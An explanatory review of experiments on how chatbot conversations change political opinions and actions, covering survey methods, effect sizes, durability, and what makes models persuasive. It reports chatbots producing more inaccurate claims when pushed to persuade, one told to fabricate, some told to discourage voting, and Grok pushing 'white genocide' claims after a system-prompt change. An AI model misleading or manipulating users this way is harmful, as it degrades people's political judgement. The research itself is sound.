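# How conversations with AI affect people's political and moral views

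## What is being asked, and how influence on people's views is measured

Chatbots are computer programs that talk with people in writing or speech. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the word has mostly meant a program that runs on a large language model, an AI system that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce replies. People use chatbots for recipes, code and homework, and some also ask them about politics and ethics, such as which candidate fits their views, whether a tax is fair, or what they owe an ageing parent.

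Political scientists, psychologists and philosophers study whether conversations with AI change people's political and moral views, how much, and for how long. Some conclude from experiments that AI persuades more strongly than campaign advertising ever has. Others reply that hardly anyone has a persuasive conversation with a chatbot unless a researcher pays them to. Some researchers hope that talking things through with a model leaves people better informed, while critics fear that people will stop working out their values for themselves. Much of the disagreement arises because researchers measure different things, so this report begins with measurement.

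### Chatbots, and the kinds of view they might change

A company can shape its chatbot at several points. The model first learns language from text in a general stage of training. Further training, called post-training, teaches it to follow instructions, to refuse certain requests, and to be brief, warm or cautious. The operator then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation and that the user normally does not see. System prompts worry people because anyone with access can rewrite one in a few minutes, whereas post-training takes data, computing power and skilled staff. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa while users were asking about baseball or sinus treatments. Its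 owner, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

"Views" here covers factual beliefs, attitudes, normative views and actions, which can change separately. Universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions attached, illustrates the differences. The belief that such a payment would lead many people to stop working is factual, and evidence bears on it directly. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month is an attitude, which surveys usually record as a number on a scale. The belief that everyone should have enough to live on, whether or not they work, is a normative view, meaning a view about what is good or just, or about how institutions should be arranged. Signing a petition is an action. Someone can learn that the payment would hardly affect employment and still oppose it because she thinks people should earn their income. Someone else can favour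 it for years without ever signing a petition.

Researchers do not always separate normative views from attitudes. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey of the field's methods by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, sorts the outcomes that studies measure into categories including beliefs, attitudes, and intentions or actions, but has no category for normative views. In practice, studies tend to include these views in attitude scores. For example, the scale that Velez and colleagues used for basic income averages two questions about the policy with a third about whether every citizen should have a guaranteed income, which is close to a statement of principle.

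Noels and colleagues also define persuasion as an intentional attempt to move someone in a specified direction. This definition fits experiments in which a chatbot is instructed to argue a case, but it excludes unintended changes, as when a user asks for the pros and cons of rent control and comes away with a different opinion. "Influence" covers both intended and unintended changes, and both matter here.

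### What campaigns could do before chatbots

A chatbot's effect on people's views should be compared with the effects of older campaign methods, which have been small in general elections. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 American studies of mail, phone calls, door-knocking and advertising, nearly all of them randomised, and added nine of their own, run with an organisation that sends canvassers from door to door. In the earlier studies, contact within two months of a general election raised support for the intended candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that contact persuades one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is one in 175. Their own nine studies increased the statistical evidence on personal contact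 more than tenfold and found an average effect of zero.

Campaign contact appeared to have larger effects in other settings. In ballot measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to guide them, the average effect was 3.2 points. In primaries it was 4.5, but the interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4, so this estimate deserves little weight. Contact early in a general election had an effect of about 2 points when researchers measured it straight away, though this interval also just includes zero, and in studies that measured later the effect had disappeared. Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that by the closing weeks of a general election, people can rely on party and have already learned from the news most of what a campaign could tell them. If that is right, opinions should be easier to change on any subject that people have heard little about and on which their party offers no guidance,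 whether a person or a chatbot is trying to persuade them. Many of the chatbot experiments concern such subjects.

Results for political advertising are similar. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, showed 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign to 34,000 people in 59 experiments, while a comparison group watched a car insurance advertisement. On average, a campaign advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intention by 0.7 percentage points, though the researchers could not distinguish the latter effect from zero. A survey company had asked these viewers to watch, so the small effects can't be explained by people skipping the advertisements.

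Television advertising has a tiny effect on each person, but enough of it can matter in a close race, according to research cited by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024). A chatbot effect of several points on an unfamiliar policy is therefore hard to compare with a figure for presidential vote choice. The fairer comparison is with the effect of about 3 points found for ballot measures, though even that was measured among people going about their lives, whereas most of the chatbot evidence comes from surveys.

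### The survey experiment, step by step

A survey experiment randomly assigns respondents to different versions of a survey. EGAP, a network of researchers who run field and survey experiments, explains in its guide *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* that because the assignment is random, differences between the groups' answers reflect the difference in treatment, plus some random noise.

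*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults across three chatbot studies. Each participant passed a short writing test, read a consent form, gave some personal details, and then rated one political statement from 0 to 100 on three separate questions. These baseline ratings record where each person started. They are mainly useful for precision, because people's opinions differ so widely that the spread can hide a modest effect, and knowing the starting points removes much of that spread.

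Asking people the same question twice could distort the results, because people like to seem consistent and may stick to their first answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, compared designs across six studies and found a large gain in precision with little or no distortion. Dozens of later papers cite that result as their only justification for asking twice. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025) point out that it rested on six experiments with practised survey-takers. They re-examined the same designs using six classic experiments on three kinds of sample and found minimal bias, with effects slightly weakened. So if asking twice distorts the chatbot results at all, it probably makes the effects look slightly too small.

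The next step is random assignment. People who seek out political arguments with a chatbot presumably differ from people who never would, so simply comparing users with non-users would mix up the chatbot's effect with those existing differences. Random assignment removes this problem, even for differences that nobody thought to measure.

The treated group then talks with a chatbot instructed to argue for a fixed position. In the British studies, participants had to complete two exchanges and could continue to ten. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) required at least three. In the better designs, the comparison group chats with a similar chatbot about something unrelated. This rules out the possibility that answers changed because participants enjoyed a few minutes with a chatbot, because time passed, or because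 they were asked the question twice. If the comparison group does nothing between the two questions, the experimenter cannot tell whether the chatbot's argument or simply chatting with it changed the treated group's answers.

Immediately afterwards, everyone answers the original questions again. Some researchers also invite people back later to see whether the change lasted or only reflected arguments that were fresh in their minds. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this after a month. Follow-ups are expensive and some participants drop out, and many studies skip them.

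### What the design leaves open

Participants may guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly, which is called a demand effect. This seems a real concern here, because a person who has just spent nine minutes hearing why rail fares should fall can work out why the next question is being asked. In the main test of the problem, *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018), Mummolo and Peterson repeated five experiments with over 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected. This did not change the effects. Even offering money for answers that fitted the hypothesis did not reliably produce them. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, by De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, reviewed the wider evidence from economics and concluded that good design is normally enough to deal with the problem.

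A blog post, *Hey, Participants in Survey Experiments Aren't Paying Attention* (2019), connects the first of these results to Gaurav Sood's work on careless answers in online surveys, and suggests that people may fail to please the researcher because they are barely reading. That would be a problem for survey research in general, but it fits the chatbot studies less well, since people who type replies for several minutes are at least reading something. Two experiments from 2026 offer more direct evidence. Orchinik and Rand found that a general warning about AI persuasion made people harder to move, and *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect. If participants had been trying to confirm that chatbots persuade, they should have moved at least as far once they were told about the persuasion. This evidence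 isn't conclusive, because a warning may also hint that the researcher now hopes for resistance. Still, demand effects look like a poor explanation for most of what the experiments find.

The harder problem is that participants are paid for their attention. The design ensures that they hear an argument, then measures its effect on them. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues note that their participants could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet stayed for seven on average, which suggests some real interest. But this doesn't show how many of them would have started a chat about the same subject in their own time, without being paid. The researchers call this perhaps the most important constraint on what their results mean in practice.

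People may also dislike political persuasion, especially by AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge descriptions of campaign outreach. Respondents thought openly persuasive outreach was less acceptable than informational outreach and more of a threat to their freedom. They also judged chatbots more harshly than human campaigners on both measures. However, they did not consistently say they were less willing to take part when the outreach used AI.

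Opinions that people make up on the spot also complicate measurement. To cover British politics broadly, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assembled some 700 policy positions, many of which a language model had drafted. Few people hold a settled opinion on most of them. A participant who has never considered an issue may set the slider to 50, and if she then hears only one side, she has nothing to weigh against it. If her answer moves, the scale gives the same number whether she changed her mind or formed an opinion for the first time. The researchers asked everyone to explain their first answer in writing, which helps identify the people who had a reason for it. It would still be wrong to dismiss such movement as an artefact, since people form many of their real opinions this way.

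Dropout can undo the benefits of random assignment. If people who are annoyed by the chatbot quit before the last question, those who remain in the treated group will look more persuaded than the full group was. In the British studies, between 1.7% and 3.5% of people left after assignment, and there was some sign that the rates differed between conditions. The researchers replaced the missing answers with the same people's baseline answers, which assumes their views didn't change, and the main results held because so few people were missing. If 3.5% of the treated group is missing and the rest moved by an average of 7 points, counting the missing people as zero lowers the average to about 6.8. In the study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 42% of people started the survey but didn't finish it. The study found no evidence that people who saw political advertisements quit more often than those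 who saw a car insurance advertisement. This supports the comparison between groups, but leaves open how well the people who finished represent the public.

Last, chatbots keep changing. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists rapidly changing systems, short artificial tasks and convenience samples among the reasons a result may not carry over. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o, seven months apart and apparently of the same size, moved participants by 8.6 and 11.8 points.

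### From answers to an effect

Suppose 1,000 people talk with a chatbot that argues for a policy, and their average support rises from 50 to 58 on a 100-point scale. A control group of another 1,000 people chats about gardening, and their average support rises from 50 to 51. The effect of the chatbot's arguments is 7 points, because 1 point of the 8-point rise would have happened anyway.

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how spread out the answers are. With an SD of 28, a 7-point effect is 7 ÷ 28 = 0.25 SD. An SD of 28 is realistic, since on the sliders in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* it was about 26 before the conversation and 27 after. But on a question where people differ less, with an SD of 14 for example, the same 7 points become 0.5 SD, and the chatbot appears twice as persuasive.

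An average shift of 7 points could mean that everyone moved by 7 points or that one person in ten moved by 70, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. To count them, researchers have to choose a cutoff on the scale and see who crosses it, and the result can sound quite different. For example, Velez and colleagues report that one openly persuasive conversation about basic income had an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale. On a single question scored as support or no support, the effect of the same conversation was 21 percentage points.

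Researchers accept the drawbacks of asking people for their views twice because adjusting for the first answer makes the estimated effect more precise. With 1,000 people in each group and no adjustment, the standard error of the 7-point difference is 28 × √(2/1,000), or about 1.25 points, and the 95% interval extends roughly 2.5 points either side. If first and second answers correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first multiplies the standard error by √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, which narrows the interval to about 1.5 points either side. Without the adjustment, that precision would take some 2,800 people per group.

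### When only some people meet the argument

Suppose the same chatbot is in ordinary use, and its operator has told it to argue for the policy whenever the subject comes up. Over some weeks, the subject comes up for only 40% of the people assigned to the chatbot. If those 40% move by 7 points and the other 60% do not move, the average for the whole group is 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.8 points. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the effect of being assigned to the chatbot whether or not the subject came up. An electoral regulator would need this figure to judge what happens to opinion when a company gives its chatbot such an instruction.

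Dividing 2.8 by 0.4 recovers the 7. This is the complier effect, the effect on people who encountered the argument because of their assignment. It measures how strong the argument is once people encounter it, but calculating it this way relies on nontrivial assumptions.

The assignment must be random, and one participant's assignment must not affect another's views, as it would if people passed the arguments on to friends in the control group. Assignment must also affect views only by exposing people to the argument, a condition that statisticians call the exclusion restriction. It fails if the secret instruction also changes the chatbot's replies on other subjects, or if a remark too slight to count as exposure still has some effect. A further condition, monotonicity, is that nobody who would have met the argument as a control misses it because they were assigned to the treatment group.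 This holds automatically when controls have no way of meeting the argument. Often they do have one, and then the right divisor is the difference in exposure between the groups. If 5% of controls meet the argument, the estimate is 2.8 ÷ 0.35 = 8.

Even when every condition holds, the 7 applies only to the people who met the argument. They may be unusually interested in the subject, and the calculation doesn't show how the other 60% would have responded. The estimate is also less precise than it looks, because the division increases the error along with the effect. With the standard error of 0.75 from before, the interval is 1.5 points either side of the 2.8, and 3.7 either side of the recovered 7. The study would need a little over six times as many participants to match the precision of the survey experiment.

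In an eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues, assignment raised exposure by 51 percentage points. Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by that figure gave a complier effect about twice as large. Kalla and Broockman used complier effects wherever they could get them. Because their estimates already allow for the voters whom canvassers and callers never reached, closed doors and unanswered telephones do not explain their estimate of zero.

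### Other ways of finding out

A field experiment randomly varies something in a product while people use it for their own purposes, rather than assigning them a conversation. The result therefore reflects factors that a survey leaves out, such as how seldom the subject comes up, whether people read the reply, and whether they switch to another product. Field experiments come closest to directly measuring effects in ordinary life. However, exposure is usually low, so samples must be large, and one study can seldom cover more than one or two topics. Because of consent rules, participants also generally know that they are in a study, even if they don't know what it is about.

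Conversation logs record what people ask chatbots and how the chatbots respond. They are the only good source on how often politics comes up, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as politics. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 American conversations from the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. Velez and colleagues report that about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, while nearly 6% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Logs cannot show that anybody changed their mind, because they contain no measure of opinion before or after the conversation, and the people who raise politics have chosen to do so.

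In an audit, researchers put the same questions to a model repeatedly and compare the answers across models, dates or descriptions of the user. Audits can detect a political slant or a sudden change in instructions without any participants. They can also check the accuracy of a chatbot's claims. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had a model with web access rate more than 466,000 claims from their persuasive conversations, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. An audit shows what a chatbot tells people, but not whether they read it, believe it or change their views because of it.

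Some researchers measure what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, sent willing participants to a separate website to sign a real petition with their name and email address, and counted only those who signed. They also measured attitudes, and the conditions that affected attitudes most were not the ones that affected signing most, which is a problem for a literature that has mostly measured attitudes. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and these participants were paid for their time. Voting is harder to observe because the ballot is secret, so researchers must either rely on what people report or randomise whole districts and use the official count. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised districts to test digital advertisements that appeared more than 1.1 million times, and found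 a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

The newest method replaces the human participant with a second model that plays the user. It costs little, can be run thousands of times, and exposes nobody to manipulation. It works adequately for testing how the chatbot behaves. Before their experiment began, Velez and colleagues replayed real opening messages under draft instructions to see how often the chatbot would take the opportunity to influence the user. The method is less reliable for measuring how people respond, because a simulated change of mind is only a model's prediction of a person's reaction. Such predictions can still be informative. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move a listener. Using it to choose replies made two openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive, but measuring that gain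 required thousands of human participants.

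## The view that AI conversation is a powerful means of political persuasion

Several research teams have argued since 2025 that campaigns now have a stronger tool than any they used before. They say that a few minutes of conversation with a language model instructed to persuade changes opinions more than an advertisement does, that part of the change lasts at least a month, and that the models are cheap enough to talk with millions of people at once. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two of the main studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at under one percentage point and wrote that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". Chatbots did persuade people in the experiments, often by a lot, but the gap between chatbots and advertising shrinks when both are tested in the same way.

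### How far a conversation moves opinion

In the largest study, a British one by Hackenburg and colleagues, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. Compared with the control group, the conversations raised support for the chatbot's position by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with it.

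To test whether conversation mattered, the researchers had some participants read a 200-word message by the same model instead. Conversation was more persuasive by 2.9 points with GPT-4o and 3.6 points with GPT-4.5, which the paper reports as advantages of 41% and 52%. The 41% figure is slightly off, since the paper gives the GPT-4o message an effect of 6.1 points, and 2.9 is 48% of that. Seven turns of conversation presumably contain more argument than 200 words, so some of the advantage may come from the amount of material rather than the exchange itself.

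The British study covered policies rather than individual politicians. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied a harder subject, the choice between candidates in a national election. Before the 2024 American presidential election, they had 2,306 citizens exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They ran similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a Nature Asia press release on the study.

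In the United States, people who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked with the pro-Harris one. The corresponding gaps were 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Each gap combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. In Canada, for example, the chatbot for the Liberal leader, Mark Carney, moved people 4.6 points towards him, and the chatbot for the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, moved people 5.2 points the other way. The average effect of one chatbot, which is the figure comparable to the British 9.4, was therefore about 5 points in Canada and Poland and about 1.4 in the United States. Vargiu and Nai describe the American result as a gain of 2–3 points for the favoured candidate, which is too high as an average over everyone.

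The chatbots were more persuasive with people who initially supported the other side. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that talking with the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

Lin and colleagues also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure that would have legalised and regulated psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without an extreme view, those whose chatbot argued for a yes vote finished 22.7 points above those whose chatbot argued for a no. People with extreme views were instead compared with a control group whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Relative to that group, 99 strong opponents of legalisation moved 14.8 points towards it, and 209 strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. The samples are small, and the interval for the opponents runs from 6 to 24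 points.

The chatbots' effect was smallest in the American presidential race, larger in Canada and Poland, and largest on a ballot question, which has no party label. Kalla and Broockman found a similar pattern for canvassing and mail. Their explanation is that people are easier to persuade when they know little and have no party to follow, which also fits the chatbot results.

### The comparison with advertising

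In the American election, the chatbots moved candidate ratings about as much as advertisements did in the study by Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, but appeared to have a larger effect on vote intention. An advertisement moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 1.25% of the scale's four-point length, while the chatbots moved ratings by 1.4 points out of 100. The share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after the pro-Harris conversation, and Trump's share rose by 1.4 points after the pro-Trump conversation, compared with 0.7 points for the advertisements. However, the two studies used different people, questions and elections.

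*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compares the persuasive effects of chatbots and campaign videos. Its two surveys included 19,145 participants and tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first survey, some participants watched a 30-to-60-second campaign video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, the lower rate that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the proposal with a chatbot that argued for it, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 points.

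The researchers had planned the same comparison for a $15 minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank. They instead used an estimate from one of their earlier studies, reweighted to match the new participants. Chatbots arguing against the higher wage moved 13.6% of people into opposition, compared with 5.9% for the video. The immigration result is more trustworthy, because the reweighting cut the video's estimated effect from 9.7% to 5.9% even though the two samples differed only slightly. The second survey had no campaign video, so the newer models in it, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, were never compared directly with an advertisement.

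On immigration, a chatbot was about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video. Newer models may have widened this advantage, since a 2025 study by an overlapping team found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and human persuasion. Still, the advantage is far smaller than the apparent gap between 10 or 20 points for a chatbot and under one for an advertisement. A video of less than a minute moved 13.5% of participants in the same survey setting. Much of the apparent gap comes from comparing chatbots on single policies with advertisements about presidential candidates. People also spent longer with the chatbot, over a median of seven turns in which it wrote 614 words.

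Some critics think the American effects are too small to matter. In the peer review file for the election study, Rand (2025), *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee doubted that 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale would mean much in a national election full of competing messages. A second referee wanted to know how many people had changed sides, because someone who moves from 100 to 98 has barely changed their view. The study also measured vote intention, which partly addresses this objection. Stated votes shifted by 1 to 2 percentage points, which would decide a close election if the shift lasted and reached enough voters. Both conditions are doubtful, particularly the second, because the researchers paid every participant to have the conversation.

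### How much of the change lasts

In the British study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained a month later. That is a respectable share, given the other news and arguments participants encountered in the meantime.

The American evidence that the effect lasts is weaker than summaries of it suggest. Lin and colleagues recontacted participants more than a month later and compared each person's lasting change with their immediate change. They interpreted the resulting coefficient, 0.34, as about a third of the effect surviving. About 16% of participants missed the follow-up, and if all of them had returned to their original views, the figure would be a quarter. A more direct test compares people who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot with people who talked to the pro-Trump one. At follow-up, the gap in candidate preference between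 the two groups was 26% of its original size and statistically indistinguishable from zero. A gap of 3 percentage points remained in the share intending to vote for Harris, but none remained in the share intending to vote for Trump.

Some of the 0.34 coefficient may also have nothing to do with the chatbot. Any single rating is a noisy measure of what someone thinks, so two ratings predict a third better than one does, even for a person whom nobody has tried to persuade. The American experiment had no comparison group of such people to show how much of the coefficient this explains, so the case for lasting effects rests mainly on the British result. A month's decay may not matter much to a campaign that can choose when to hold its conversations, since it could hold them in the final week.

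### What makes a model more persuasive

If persuasive power simply grew with model size, the companies and governments with the most computing power would hold most of it. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuasive power grows with size, and compared size with other things a persuader could change. The table shows how many points each change added to a conversation's effect.

| Change | Points added |
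|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in the model's first stage of training | 1.6 |
| A later release of GPT-4o instead of an earlier one | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion, in openly available models | 2.3 |
| The same method in companies' own leading models | 0.6 |
| Training on transcripts of successful conversations | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
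| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of only "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

Among models that the researchers had put through identical post-training, larger ones were more persuasive. Among the companies' finished products, the relationship between size and persuasiveness was too weak to detect, and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger. OpenAI presumably did not set out to make this version more persuasive than the August 2024 one, but its changes to post-training had that effect. The gain was larger than the researchers would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

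The claim that persuasion will be cheap depends largely on the third row. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop, and choosing among a dozen or more drafts at each turn raised its effect from about 6 points to about 9, level with the earlier GPT-4o. Someone with modest means could do this without any company's permission. The companies' safeguards also did little to prevent persuasion. In the two surveys by Chen and colleagues, the commercial chatbots agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation but one, in which Claude discussed both sides instead.

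The last row of the table shows that personalisation had a small effect, which may surprise readers who remember Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy whose claims about targeting individual voters caused a scandal after the votes of 2016. Hackenburg and colleagues personalised in three ways. They put the person's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, trained models on such data together with nine facts about each person, such as age and party, and used the same data to choose replies. On average this added 0.43 points, and no version added more than one. In Poland, Lin and colleagues removed the personal details from the chatbot's instructions, and the effect fell by 1.6 points, with an interval from a fall of 6.0 to a rise of 2.9. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that a message GPT-4 had tailored to a person's traits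 did no better than a generic one.

These results agree, and the worry about tailored arguments looks overstated when the tailoring relies on the kind of data campaigns usually hold. However, even a chatbot that starts with no information can respond to whatever the person types, so the "non-personalised" chatbots were already tailoring their arguments to some extent. And none of these experiments gave a model the long record of its user's worries, habits and ways of reasoning that a commercial chatbot may have after months of use.

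### Facts as the means of persuasion

In Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave their chatbots one of eight sets of instructions. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points against 8.3 for the basic instruction. Political psychologists have often doubted that facts would change minds, on the grounds that people defend their group's position against whatever evidence they meet. Two methods that researchers regard well, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Moral reframing recasts a position in terms of the listener's own values, and in deep canvassing the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and discusses them without judgement.

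The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight sets of instructions, those that produced more claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight sets of instructions, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. In a broader analysis of all the experimental conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness. This would help explain why a model can be persuasive, since it can produce twenty relevant claims about rail fares or planning law in a few minutes, which very few canvassers could do.

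Lin and colleagues also told some chatbots not to use facts. The gap between the two Canadian groups then fell from 10.0 points to 4.2, and the gap in Poland from 9.9 to 2.2. Without facts, the chatbot for Karol Nawrocki, the right-wing candidate in Poland, even moved his own supporters 3.3 points towards his opponent.

Chen and colleagues seem to disagree. They used the same fact-heavy instruction as the British team and found no average benefit over a plain one, but the results differed greatly between models. The instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and lowered GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. When they had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten tactics, the use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the participant ring a state representative, had the strongest relation,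 and rebutting the participant had a negative one.

Those ratings are weak evidence of which tactics persuade people. A chatbot rebuts people who are resisting and suggests a phone call to people who are starting to agree, so the tactics may be a result of the persuasion rather than its cause. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own analysis. They also object that a model told to avoid facts may argue worse in general, which would exaggerate Lin and colleagues' result. The chatbots without facts also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and anticipated fewer objections.

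Relevant information probably accounts for much of the change in opinions across the three studies, although no single experiment isolates facts from everything else that changes with them. Instructing a model to supply more information seems to have reliably made models from early 2025 more persuasive, but not those released later that year. Newer models may already select evidence well when given a plain instruction, in which case telling them to add more could make the conversation less persuasive.

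### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of their chatbots' claims as accurate, but the changes that made a chatbot more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. With the fact-heavy instruction, 62% of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The later GPT-4o was also about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the earlier one. When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, the estimated persuasive effect rose to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed at first. Under those settings, the chatbots made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation instead of the usual 5.6, and 30% of them were inaccurate instead of 16%.

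The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate, but it was no more persuasive and, if anything, slightly less so. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage after controlling for the total number of claims. The errors seem more likely to occur because a model pushed to make many claims runs short of good ones. Accuracy and persuasiveness need not conflict, since one of the training methods raised accuracy by about 5 points without reducing persuasion. But an operator who cares only about persuading people has no particular reason to fix the errors.

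In the election experiments, Lin and colleagues had a model with web access score the chatbots' statements for accuracy from 0 to 100. The chatbots for the right-wing candidate scored lower in all three countries, by 22.5 points in the United States, about 6 in Poland and about 5 in Canada. Twelve other models showed the same pattern when they wrote opening replies to the American participants, so the American result did not depend on the particular chatbot. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the models' knowledge.

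The scoring model may itself have been biased. The researchers compared its scores with those of professional fact-checkers on a separate set of news articles and found a correlation of 0.79. They also showed 80 statements with their scores to about 400 Democrats and 400 Republicans, who on average agreed with every score. That is somewhat reassuring, although it is easier to agree with a score you have already seen than to reach it independently. The published examples also show that the scores mix up falsehood with one-sidedness. The model gave 0 out of 100 to both a passage praising Harris's honesty and one praising Trump's integrity, partly because they were biased or subjective. It marked down a passage on school choice for leaving out the critics. The exact size of the American gap therefore deserves less weight than its direction.

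### From opinions to actions

Opinions have little political effect unless people act on them. A 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether chatbots could get people to act. The 14,779 participants, again British adults, talked with a leading model for about seven minutes on average. The model tried to persuade them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare, while a control group chatted about something neutral.

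In the first experiment the conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points, and in the second by 19.7. These effects were at least as large as those in many other randomised studies of petition signing that the researchers reviewed, including some of face-to-face canvassing. Participants were also 11.3 points more likely to leave a charitable donation with the organisation behind the petition rather than switch it to another charity. Effects were modest on acts that took more money or effort. People gave about 8 pence more out of a bonus payment. They also clicked a screen 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, to raise money, but this effect disappeared when the researchers excluded one petition, on child poverty.

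Two correlations are part of the evidence that changing people's opinions and getting their signatures are different things. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These numbers are less conclusive than they look. With only eight strategies, the true value of the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the strategies' effects on signing were all between 16 and 24 points, a narrow range that makes any relationship hard to see.

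The findings on information provide better evidence. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their opinions moved (0.87 in the first experiment) but had no detectable relation to whether they signed. In the second experiment, the fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a chatbot free to combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

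The researchers explain this with an old distinction in the study of campaigns, between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. Most of the change in opinion was among people who did not support the petition at first, while most of the signatures came from people who already did. Someone who has favoured nuclear disarmament for years does not need new facts about it, but may never have been shown a petition and urged to sign it.

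Similarly, in the American election experiment, talking to a chatbot that argued for their candidate raised supporters' own estimates of how likely they were to vote by 2.4 to 2.6 points. The researchers also told the chatbots to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting, with arguments such as that a single vote makes no difference, but this had no detectable effect. Getting sympathisers to act may help a campaign more than changing opinions does, and studies that measure only opinions will miss it.

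### Whether conversation adds anything to a good argument

Argyle and colleagues provide the main experimental evidence against the power of dialogue. In May 2024 they ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on how far schoolteachers should bring their own social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position in one of four ways: a single generic message, a single message tailored to the person, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the chatbot borrowed a counselling technique, asking questions and letting people find their own reasons to change.

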